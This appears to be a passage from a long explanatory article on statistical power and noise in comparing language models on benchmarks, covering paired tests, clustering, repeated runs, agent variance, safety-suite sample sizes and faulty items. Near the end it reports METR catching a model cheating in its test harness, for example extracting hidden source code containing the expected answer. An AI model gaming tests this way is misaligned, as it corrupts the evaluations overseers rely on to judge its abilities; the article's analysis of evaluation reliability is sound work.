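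In the paired test, the minimum detectable effect is 4.9 points, while the threshold for significance is about 3.4 points. The test can still detect true gains smaller than 4.9 points, but it misses them more often. It would detect a true gain of 3.4 points about half the time.

To use the formula, the developer needs a rough estimate of how often the models will disagree before running the test. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) suggests basing it on results from separate validation questions, trends in earlier comparisons or, if neither is available, a standard assumption. Validation questions work well if they resemble the test. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the rate at which pairs of models agreed on the validation questions had a correlation of 0.99 with the rate at which they agreed on the test questions. A developer with a long line of models can also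 check how often the last two versions disagreed.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of how often two models disagree. If they disagree on 15 of 100 pilot questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%, and detecting a 2-point gain could take from 1,800 to 4,600 questions. Jarmak recommends adding a margin for this uncertainty. The pilot is even worse at predicting the gain itself, because its standard error is about 4 points, twice the gain the developer is looking for.

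*Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes how to revise a medical trial's sample size partway through if the planners misjudged how often paired results would disagree. The target difference stays fixed, and the review doesn't reveal which treatment is ahead. A developer can do the same by having a colleague report only how many questions the two models disagree on. If the plan assumed they would disagree on 15% of questions and the rate turns out to be 25%, the test needs about two thirds more questions.

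When a test is small, it helps to plan around the number of disagreements, meaning the pairs on which the answers differ. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment, raised the number of paired prompts in its test of refusals from 30 to 50 after a power calculation. Even with 50 pairs, it can detect only strong bias. Reliably detecting a 3-to-1 split takes about 30 disagreements, so the models' answers would have to differ on 60% of the pairs. *Qistas* also has its software mark any subgroup with fewer than 25 pairs as "insufficient sample", which stops researchers from testing it.

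Asking each question several times can also lower the minimum detectable effect, because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Under the same assumptions, even an unlimited number of answers would only lower it to about 6.6 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having just 198 questions.

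### A calculator shortcut that halves the sample

A developer without a paired sample-size calculator can multiply the sample size from an unpaired one by 1 − ρ. This is a reasonable shortcut if the unpaired calculation includes the variance of both models, but some formulas include only one model's variance.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) illustrates the mistake with two models that score 65% and 60% and whose results have a correlation of 0.30. The correct number of paired questions is 1,028, but three of the five formulas and programs it compares reportedly give 736 per model before the adjustment and 515 after it. A developer who used 515 questions would expect 80% power but get about 50%. In the running example, the same error would give 1,500 questions instead of 3,000.

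The shortcut does little harm when the gap is so large that the benchmark has far more questions than the correct calculation requires, but gaps between successive versions are rarely that large. Kotawala doesn't claim to know how often published evaluations make the mistake. Results can depend on a program's conventions and settings, so it is worth checking first that a calculator gives about 1,470 questions per model for an unpaired test of 65% against 60%.

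### Many published comparisons are too small

Card and colleagues showed in 2020 that language researchers were often comparing models on tests that were too small. They gathered 57 claims of improvement on GLUE, then a standard benchmark of language-understanding tasks, from 14 papers. They predicted that only 46% of these comparisons had adequate power. Most of the papers hadn't reported a significance test.

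The problem varied a lot between tasks. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, the smallest gain that the 1,725 test items could reliably detect was 1.62 points, but the average claimed gain was 0.63. On RTE, a test of logical inference with 3,000 items, the smallest detectable gain was 1.23 points and the average claimed gain was 3.89. Card and colleagues recommended enlarging or retiring the tests that could no longer detect typical gains. The same calculation still applies, although the models they studied are long obsolete.

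Wei and colleagues found the same thing in human ratings of Microsoft's translation systems. For English to French, past evaluations could reliably detect a difference of at least 3.8 points on a 100-point scale, but the median difference between systems was 1.2. In their simulation, detecting a 3-point difference took 404 judgments, a 1-point difference 3,434 and a half-point difference 12,498. The number of judgments needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference, although they call the growth exponential.

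Kotawala applied paired calculations to more recent models. The main measure is the resolution ratio:

resolution ratio = questions in the benchmark / questions needed to detect a gap of the observed size

The test size needed assumes a 5% significance level and 80% power. A pair of models is "resolved" if the ratio of the actual test size to the size needed is at least 1. In the running example, the ratio is 500 / 3,000, or about 0.17, so the pair is not resolved.

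Kotawala first compared five open-weights models on four tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gives 40 pairs, and found 11 of them unresolved:

| Observed gap | Pairs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

The other comparison used the ten best models on that leaderboard's MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Even with that many questions, four of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking were unresolved.

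The MMLU-Pro results also show that, in a paired comparison, the number of questions needed to detect a gap depends on how often the two models disagree. Two closely related models, calme-3.1-78b and CalmeRys-78B-Orpo, were 1.73 points apart and disagreed on 360 questions. Detecting that gap takes 778 questions. Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz were slightly further apart, at 1.88 points, but disagreed on 3,134 questions, so detecting their gap takes 5,787 questions.

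The scores of two successive versions, calme-3.1-78b and calme-3.2-78b, had a correlation of 0.92. If the scores of the two models in the running example were that closely correlated, about 500 questions would be enough to detect a 2-point gain. Counting on this is risky because a new version may be trained quite differently, and if a model's answers vary between runs, that also lowers the correlation.

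Across the 40 pairs, the unpaired calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's formula for the number of questions is paired. To check the paired formula, Kotawala drew repeated samples of the recommended size from three real comparisons. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples, close to the intended 80%.

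Kotawala states explicitly that a low resolution ratio does not show that two models are equal. The difference can still be statistically significant, because a ratio of 1 requires an observed gap of 2.8 standard errors, while significance requires only 1.96, which corresponds to a ratio of about 0.5. For example, ultiima-72B-v1.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, one of the four unresolved MMLU-Pro pairs, differ by 0.86 points with a p-value of 0.008, which is fairly strong evidence of a difference. The result for Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, is borderline. Gemma-7B leads by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions, and the p-value is 0.049 or 0.054 depending on the version of McNemar's test.

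For a single pair, the ratio contains the same information as the p-value on a different scale. It is also unreliable when the observed gap is close to zero. On the Winogrande task, one model won 121 of the disagreements and the other won 120, which implies that a test would need 2.4 million questions. One different answer would change that number enormously, so the smallest gain worth detecting is a much better input for planning a test than the observed gap.

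*JudgeSense* shows why a null result from a small test deserves suspicion. An early version tested three AI judges from one company and reported that rewording the prompt had no effect on how they assessed factuality. A later version tested 24 judges, and only four had effects below the 0.02 threshold. For ten of the 24, the test was still too small to reliably detect an effect as large as the one it measured.

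It is better to publish the minimum detectable effect next to the scores. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) did this for MedHELM, a set of 35 medical benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the values ranged from 0.007 for summarising medical conversations to 0.092 for spotting racial bias. A gain of 0.02 would be easy to detect on the first benchmark and very hard to detect on the second. Bedi and colleagues also claim that these values support the significance of the differences they found, but that doesn't follow. A minimum detectable effect is the smallest difference a benchmark can reliably detect, so the observed differences still need their own significance tests.

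### Questions that come in groups

All of these calculations assume that each question is a separate draw from the pool. But many benchmarks include several questions about one document, or the same problem translated into several languages. A model that misreads the document may get all of those questions wrong, so ten questions about one document contain less information than ten about different documents.

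Clustered standard errors allow for this by treating the group as the sampling unit. Miller calculated them for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and 1.1 times as large on the reading test RACE-H. These figures are for single scores. A comparison of two models depends instead on whether the *differences* between their scores cluster, and they may not if a hard passage is equally hard for both.

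The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the number of questions needed:

design effect = 1 + (average group size − 1) × correlation of the differences within a group

Suppose the 500 questions in the example come from 50 documents, with ten questions each, and the correlation of the differences within a document is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so detecting a 2-point gain takes about 5,700 questions instead of 3,000. The minimum detectable effect of the existing test rises from 4.9 points to 6.8. Adding questions about new documents would lower it much more than adding questions about the same 50, which could never get it below 4.9 points.

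When questions fall into very large groups, even a tiny correlation within groups matters. MMLU-Pro has about 859 questions per subject. Kotawala found that the 6.6-point gap between the models ranked fourth and fifth was concentrated in certain subjects, with a within-subject correlation of 0.036. That correlation raised the number of questions needed to resolve the gap from 433 to 13,621, more than the benchmark has. For the models ranked fifth and sixth, the number rose from 5,787 to 39,009. Accounting for clustering by subject left six of the nine pairs unresolved instead of four.

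How seriously to take the higher count depends on which subjects the developer cares about. If only the 14 subjects in the test matter, chance plays no part in which subjects were included, and the original count of four unresolved pairs is reasonable. If they stand in for all the subjects users might ask about, the count of six is fairer. The count also depends on how the questions are grouped. Splitting each subject in half gave five unresolved pairs, and grouping questions by difficulty gave nine. A sensible default is to group questions by the material their writers based them on, such as a passage, a source problem or a template, and to decide on this before seeing the scores.

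### Rare failures need their own calculation

Safety tests often count rare events, such as a model giving harmful instructions. If the old model fails on 1% of test prompts and the new one fails on 0.5%, the failure rate has halved, but the gain is only half a percentage point.

If each model gets its own prompts, the calculation is:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005² ≈ 3,700 prompts per model

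The 1.645 replaces 1.96 because the test is one-sided. It tests only for an improvement, so the whole 5% false-alarm rate applies to that direction. A two-sided test requires about 4,700 prompts. A developer who also wants to know whether the new model has become more dangerous should use the two-sided test.

Both numbers are far below the 96,000 questions needed to detect a half-point gain near 80%, because results vary much less when nearly all are the same. But the requirement grows quickly as failures become rarer. In a one-sided test, detecting that a failure rate has halved takes about 37,000 prompts per model if the rate starts at 0.1%, and about 370,000 if it starts at 0.01%.

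Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed here too. In the best case, the new model fails only on prompts that the old one also failed, and roughly 1,300 prompts are enough to show that a 1% failure rate has halved. If the two models' failures are unrelated, using the same prompts gives almost no reduction.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from July, calculated the power of eight widely used safety suites to detect a halving of the failure rate from 1%. None reached 80%. These are four of them:

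| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

The failure rates are assumed to be the same for every suite, so the figures reflect only the number of prompts in each. The suites also don't all measure the same thing. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Still, 520 prompts seem too few to detect an improvement when the old model is expected to fail about five times and the new one about three.

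When failures are common, more of the same suites have adequate power. If the old model fails 8% of the time, detecting a halving of that rate takes about 430 prompts per model, and half of the suites have adequate power. Using harder prompts can therefore greatly reduce the number a test needs, as long as the improvement on them is similar to the improvement on ordinary prompts.

A suite that is too small to compare two models can still put an upper bound on one model's failure rate. If a model fails on none of 520 independent prompts, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such prompts is below 0.57%. Kaur considers this adequate for ruling out a 1% rate, which takes only 299 prompts without a failure. It isn't enough to rule out a 0.1% rate, since a model with that rate would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. That would take nearly 3,000 prompts without a failure. Passing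 every prompt also doesn't show that the new model is safer than the old one, which may have passed them all too.

Safety prompts often come in families too, because people write them from templates and paraphrases. With 25 prompts per family and a within-family correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones.

Counting the wrong unit makes this worse. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports problems on four of 328 harmful prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card counts only the prompts with a flagged response. The result supports a failure rate of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. The rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, can't be calculated because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

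For the rarest failures, Kaur argues that developers should stop enlarging fixed sets of prompts and use attacks that are better at telling safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a campaign by expert attackers succeeds against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if the unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.05%. These success rates are invented for illustration, and measuring real ones requires a model already known to be unsafe. A campaign also counts as one trial however many prompts the attackers send, because each attempt builds on the last. Counting a hundred such attempts as a hundred independent trials would greatly overstate the size of the test.

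## Measuring and reducing the noise

Even with a paired comparison, the 500-question test in the running example has a minimum detectable effect of 4.9 points, and the gain is only 2 points. Adding questions would lower that minimum, but good questions are expensive to write. A developer can often lower it with the existing questions by reducing the noise in the scores, and the right way to do that depends on where the noise comes from.

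### Data noise and prediction noise

Data noise is variation that comes from which questions happen to be in the test. Prediction noise is variation that comes from a model answering the same question differently on different runs. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, splits the variance of a score into these two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

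Suppose a model has a fixed chance pᵢ of answering question i correctly. The prediction variance is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all questions. The data variance is the variance of pᵢ across questions, which is large when some questions are much harder than others.

Two hypothetical models, Erratic and Steady, both score 80% on average. Erratic has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, so its prediction variance is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 and its data variance is zero. Steady always gets the same four fifths of the questions right and the rest wrong, so its data variance is 0.16 and its prediction variance is zero. Both models have a total variance of 0.16, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points on 500 questions.

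If the developer reruns the same 500 questions, Erratic's score will move by about 1.8 points each time, and Steady's will never move. The spread between reruns measures only prediction noise, because the questions stay the same. Steady could easily have scored 78% or 82% on another 500 questions from the same pool, so the developer would be wrong to conclude that its score is exact.

Ignoring data noise is still a common mistake. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a protocol for evaluating software-engineering systems, compares two models by running each one repeatedly on HumanEval's 164 problems and testing whether the two sets of overall scores differ. With enough runs, this will detect any difference on those problems, however small, but it doesn't test whether the difference would hold on other problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the published error bars of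 Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a command line, for the same reason. Ignoring data noise is reasonable only if the questions in the test are the only ones that matter, as in a driving test with published questions.

### Pairing and repetition remove different noise

The variance of the difference between two models also splits into data variance and prediction variance. The data variance measures how much the new model's true lead varies from question to question. Difficulty that affects both models equally doesn't add to it, so a paired comparison removes much of the data noise. Pairing doesn't reduce prediction noise, because the random variation in one model's answer to a question is independent of the other's, so their prediction variances add.

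Repetition has the opposite effect. If each model answers every question K times and the developer averages the results, the prediction variance shrinks by a factor of K and the data variance stays the same:

standard error of the gain = √((data variance + prediction variance / K) / n)

### How large each kind of noise is

Miller recommended repeated answers but gave no data on how much they help with real models. Wang measured this with a method called all-pairs comparison, which uses question-by-question results to calculate the variance of the difference between every pair of models on a benchmark. Where models answered each question several times, the method also splits that variance into its two parts. Wang did this for more than 100,000 pairs.

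Most benchmarks turned out to have a characteristic noise level that depends little on which two models the developer compares. For two models with a similar accuracy p, Wang gives a rule of thumb:

variance of the difference ≈ p(1 − p)

This is half the variance of an unpaired comparison. For two models that score around 81%, it is 0.154, the same value calculated in the previous section from an assumed correlation of 0.5. Anyone who knows two published scores and the number of questions can therefore estimate the standard error of a paired comparison without seeing the individual answers.

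Wang's explanation is that both models have the same chance of success on any given question, and that these chances follow a U-shaped beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, so models get most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Each model's variance is then half data noise and half prediction noise. Pairing cancels the data noise, leaving the two models' prediction noise, which adds up to p(1 − p).

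The rule has exceptions. When models do little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test, the noise is closer to that of two unrelated models. Closely related models can have much less noise than the rule predicts. Kotawala's two calme models disagreed on only 3% of the MMLU-Pro questions, while the rule predicts at least 16% for any accuracy between 20% and 80%. Successive versions may be just as closely related, so the rule is best used for a first estimate, before the developer can count the disagreements.

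Wang also found that in paired comparisons, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. Wang had about 1,000 answers per question for MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. The balance depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total noise hardly changed.

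When prediction noise dominates, pairing and repetition are much more effective together than separately. Wang calculated typical values for HumanEval and models that score around 50%:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Lead needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
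| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Either method alone leaves one kind of noise untouched, and that remaining noise limits the test.

In a second example, Wang compared the progress of two training runs that started from the same model, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs and feature requests. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. A paired analysis put one run ahead by 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging the results of five consecutive checkpoints, or saved stages of training, raised this to 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a difference. Because the average covers a stretch of training, it supports the claim that one run was generally ahead, but it is weaker evidence about any single checkpoint that the developer might release.

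### More answers or more questions

Suppose that in the running example, the paired data variance is 0.03 and the paired prediction variance is 0.12. Their sum is close to the 0.154 used before. With 500 questions, the developer gets:

| Answers per question | Answers per model | Minimum detectable effect | Power to detect a true 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 4.9 points | 21% |
| 5 | 2,500 | 2.9 points | 49% |
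| 20 | 10,000 | 2.4 points | 65% |
| Unlimited | – | 2.2 points | 73% |

Going from one answer per question to five lowers the minimum detectable effect by 2 points, but going from five to twenty lowers it by only another half a point and requires four times as many answers. No number of repeats lowers it below 2.2 points.

If new questions took no extra effort to obtain, adding them would always be better than collecting more answers to the same ones. With 2,500 different questions and one answer to each, the minimum detectable effect is 2.2 points, which 500 questions can match only with unlimited repeated answers. Detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power takes about 2,900 questions with one answer each or 1,060 with five, and at least 590 no matter how many times the models answer each question.

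In reality, questions cost money to write and check. If the developer can buy both questions and answers, the cheapest combination for a given precision has this many answers per question:

K = √((cost of a question / cost of one answer from each model) × (prediction variance / data variance))

If a question costs $50 and a pair of answers costs 50 cents, the best number of pairs per question is √(100 × 4), or 20. If the models are agents and a pair of attempts costs $12.50, the best number drops to 4.

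Repeated runs can't fully make up for a small number of questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) notes that in autumn 2025 Artificial Analysis ran AIME25, a 30-question maths contest, ten times, but ran the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro only once. This is a sensible way to divide a budget, but with a data variance of 0.03, even unlimited answers to 30 questions would leave a minimum detectable effect of about 9 points.

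### Analysing repeated answers

Before testing for significance, the developer has to average each model's answers to a question, so that each question contributes one difference. Otherwise, as Kübler and colleagues explain, repeated runs make a lead look more significant than it is. Suppose each model gives the same answers on every run, and the new model wins 44 of the 78 questions on which they disagree. Counting ten runs separately would turn this into 440 wins out of 780. McNemar's test would then put the lead at 3.6 standard errors instead of 1.1, although the extra runs contain no new information.

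The variance of these averaged differences is the right one for calculating the standard error of the gain, but it overstates the data noise because some prediction noise is left in it. With five answers per question, the running example would show a variance of 0.054 instead of the true data variance of 0.03. A developer who wants to plan the next test needs the two parts separately:

1. For each question, calculate the variance of each model's K answers, dividing by K − 1 rather than K.
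2. Average these variances over all questions and add the two models' results. This is the prediction variance.
3. Subtract the prediction variance divided by K from the variance of the averaged differences. The remainder is the data variance.

In Wang's check on MATH500 with five answers per question, skipping the subtraction made the estimated data variance wrong by about 70%, and adding questions didn't fix the error.

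### Why agents vary so much between runs

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results, so a small difference early on can change everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much this affects scores. It tested three open-weights models, each in two agent programs at two temperatures, and ran all twelve combinations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

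The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. An agent using the model Qwen3-32B scored from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most likely next word. Runs can still differ at this setting because computers round the results of long sums, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware and with the other requests the server is handling.

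A difference of one word can decide whether the agent succeeds. In two of the runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning on one task was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first agent looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the noise, and it can change the performance the developer is trying to measure. In one agent program, it cut the score of the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against adjusting the temperature to reduce variance, and this result supports that advice.

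An agent's average score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks vary between runs. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an early coding agent. Each run solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks, but the agent solved 32.7% of them at least once. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, one agent's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1 across runs, even though the software started in the same state each time.

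Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers include only prediction noise, so they apply to performance on those 500 tasks. If we also include a paired data variance of 0.03, nine runs would detect a true 2-point gain only about half the time.

### When the average is the wrong score

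Averaging measures how often a single answer is right, so it suits products whose users ask once and use the answer they get. Wang recommends it for most controlled experiments but warns that it can be misleading when a product combines several answers.

Suppose the old model has a 60% chance of being right on every question and the new one has 90%. If the product asks the model many times and takes the most common answer, both models will get nearly everything right, and the 30-point gain will nearly disappear. Or suppose the old model has a 10% chance on every question, while the new one always solves half and never solves the rest. The new model's average is five times as high. But if the product can check answers reliably and keep trying, as it can with formal proofs, the old model will eventually solve every question, while the new one will solve only half.

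These measures can differ widely. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' set-ups, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. Someone who can check the agent's work cares about the 52.9%, while someone who lets it run unsupervised may care more about the 15.5%.

Sampling more answers per question can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. In another of Wang's examples, two models have a 60% and a 61% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. With one answer per question, the standard error is about 7 points, too large to detect the difference. Enough answers per question would reveal it, even if 1 point is less than the smallest gain worth detecting.

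### Differences that averaging does not remove

Repeating runs reduces only the noise that varies randomly from run to run. If the new model always runs on a better machine than the old one, every run includes that advantage, and averaging does not reduce it.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the same Claude model with the same harness scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when its computing resources were unlimited than when they were strictly limited. Each task in the benchmark runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own memory and processing power, and has a recommended amount of both. Anthropic tested six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit.

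This increase had two causes. Under strict enforcement, a container shut down as soon as it exceeded its allowance, and infrastructure errors hit 5.8% of tasks. Tripling the allowance cut the errors to 2.1% but didn't significantly change the score (p = 0.40), because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4, because the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory, which in effect made the test easier.

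SWE-bench tasks need less memory. When Anthropic gave the agent up to five times as much memory on 227 of them, with ten attempts each, the score rose by 1.54 points. Anthropic ran these experiments internally and hasn't rigorously tested other developers' models. But even the smaller effect is three quarters of the gain in the running example.

More repetition makes this kind of error worse. Suppose the new model is no better than the old one, but runs with extra memory that adds 1.54 points. With one answer per question, the 500-question test would show a significant difference about 14% of the time. With twenty answers per question, it would do so about 44% of the time, because the smaller standard error makes the false gain easier to detect.

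Giving both models the same resources prevents this, though the limit can still suit one model better. On a task that involves fitting a statistical network, some models start by installing a large set of standard Python packages, and under a strict limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory. Anthropic therefore recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher cut-off, and that readers distrust leads of under 3 points until they know the set-ups match.

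A developer can turn some set-up differences into random noise. Anthropic noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of server traffic. If the old model runs at night and the new one in the morning, the observed gain includes that variation. Mixing the two models' runs in random order spreads the variation over both models, and repeating the test on several days averages it out.

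### Comparing a model with itself

An A/A test checks the whole procedure by comparing a model with itself. The true gain is zero, so any measured gain is an error. The name comes from A/B tests, in which web companies show two versions of a page to different users.

1. Enter the predecessor twice, once as the "old" model and once as the "new" one. Run the "new" copy exactly as the real new model will run, on the same servers and with the same scoring program.
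2. Analyse the results with the planned test, and record the observed gain and the p-value.
3. Repeat this with fresh runs as often as the budget allows.
4. Check that about 5% of the p-values are below 0.05 and that the observed gains scatter evenly around zero.

One significant result in an A/A comparison isn't a failure, but ten or more in 100 comparisons would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The size of the observed gains is also useful to know. With the prediction variance assumed above, two single runs of the predecessor would differ by 2 points or more about one time in five.

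Few developers can do 100 fresh runs. *t-Testing the Waters* (Jeunen, 2025) describes a check for web experiments that reuses existing data, splitting it at random many times and comparing the two halves. If the analysis is sound, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures how far they depart from that. Jeunen made 5,000 such comparisons for each of 50 kinds of user action in a log of about 2 million users. Most kinds of action passed, but several failed, so the usual confidence intervals for those were unreliable. A developer with twenty stored answers per question could split them at random into two groups of ten. This checks the statistics but can't detect a difference between servers, since all the answers come from the same set-up.

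Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command on 25,282 items from six benchmarks. The score changed on 331 items, with 163 favouring the first run and 168 the second, so their test, which looks only for declines, rightly found none. They then changed the serving software, the number of processors and the type of processor, none of which should affect quality. The score changed on up to 2.8% of the items, but there was still no significant decline. A two-sided version of the test wouldn't have found a difference either.

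The pattern of a failed A/A test helps to locate the fault:

- Too many significant results in both directions mean that the standard error is too small. The developer may have counted repeated answers as separate questions, or a server fault may have spoiled many answers at once.
- Gains that lean in one direction point to a difference in set-up, such as a shorter time limit on one server.
- Too few significant results mean that the standard error is too large. An unpaired formula would do this. In the running example, it would produce a false alarm only about once in 700 A/A tests, at the cost of missing many real gains.

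A huge difference usually means something is broken. When Kübler and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B, it scored 18%, compared with 57% for the original. The drop was much smaller when they ran the same compressed model in different serving software, which pointed to a bug in the first software rather than damage from the compression.

An A/A test, which compares a model with itself, can't show whether the analysis handles data noise properly. The model has the same chance of success on each question in both runs, so the paired data variance is zero whichever questions are used.

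Developers who want to test a new training method can run a similar check by training two models with the same method but different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during training. Wang compared many such pairs. Fewer pairs differed significantly on HellaSwag than would be expected by chance, but more did on the question-answering benchmark NQ, probably because some seeds had produced better models than others. A developer who trains only one model with each method could therefore mistake a lucky seed for a better method, and repeating the test on those two models would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

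## Choosing test items that can show an improvement

Reducing noise makes a small gain easier to detect. A developer can also make the measured gain larger by choosing questions on which a better model has room to score higher.

In the paired test from the running example, both models had the same result on 422 of the 500 questions. Suppose 300 of those 422 are so easy that both models always get them right. All 78 disagreements are then among the other 200 questions, on which the old model scores 50% and the new one 55%.

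Removing the 300 easy questions raises the observed gain from 2 points to 5, but it also raises the standard error from 1.8 points to 4.4, so the gain is still only 1.13 standard errors. Removing them saves the cost of running them, but it makes the test better at detecting the gain only if the developer replaces them with more questions like the other 200. With only questions of that kind, detecting the gain takes about 1,200 questions instead of 3,000.

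Users ask easy questions too, so a gain on hard questions has to be scaled to estimate the gain they will see. The company that breaks even at 2 points has to multiply the 5-point gain by the share of hard questions, 200/500, which gives 2 points again. It should also keep some easy questions in the test, because a new version can break things that used to work. If the new model gets ten more hard questions right but six more easy ones wrong, the overall gain is 0.8 points, and a test with only hard questions would miss the loss.

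### Tests near their ceiling

A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that a better model can hardly score higher. Suppose a new version makes half as many mistakes as its predecessor. If the predecessor scores 80%, the new version gains 10 points, which about 100 questions are enough to detect by Wang's rule of thumb for the variance. If the predecessor scores 98%, the new version gains only 1 point, which takes about 1,200 questions to detect.

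METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, ran into this limit in 2026. It estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Estimating this requires tasks long enough for the model to fail. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, increasing the number that take a human at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. The new mix of tasks also changed the horizon estimates, raising GPT-5's by 55% and lowering that of one GPT-4 version by 57%.

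By June even this suite was too easy. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
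|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the doubtful attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which were the most informative. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. More runs of the short tasks would not have helped, because Sol's horizon depends on tasks that the suite mostly lacks.

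### Faulty items

A test can also have a hidden ceiling, well below 100%, because some of its questions have wrong answer keys or impossible requirements.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or 16% of the full benchmark. If no model could solve any of those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and models scoring 80% and 82% would already be close to that limit.

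In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details and rejected many working programs. In OpenAI's example, from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called "get_annotation" that the task never mentions. A model can pass only if it guesses the name or has seen the original fix, so a gain on this problem could reflect memory rather than skill. Another problem comes from a code change that fixed three bugs in the mathematics library SymPy. The task describes only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three, so models often fix the described bug and still fail.

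The newer SWE-bench Pro has the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and warns that such faults can distort safety decisions based on the scores.

Suppose 30% of the questions in the running example were broken, shrinking the 2-point gain to 1.4 points. If both models always failed the broken questions, detecting the gain would take about 4,300 questions instead of 3,000. If the models passed or failed them at random, and disagreed on them as often as on sound questions, it would take about 6,200.

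### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, gives a way to measure how informative each question is. A common version describes the chance that a model answers a question correctly as:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

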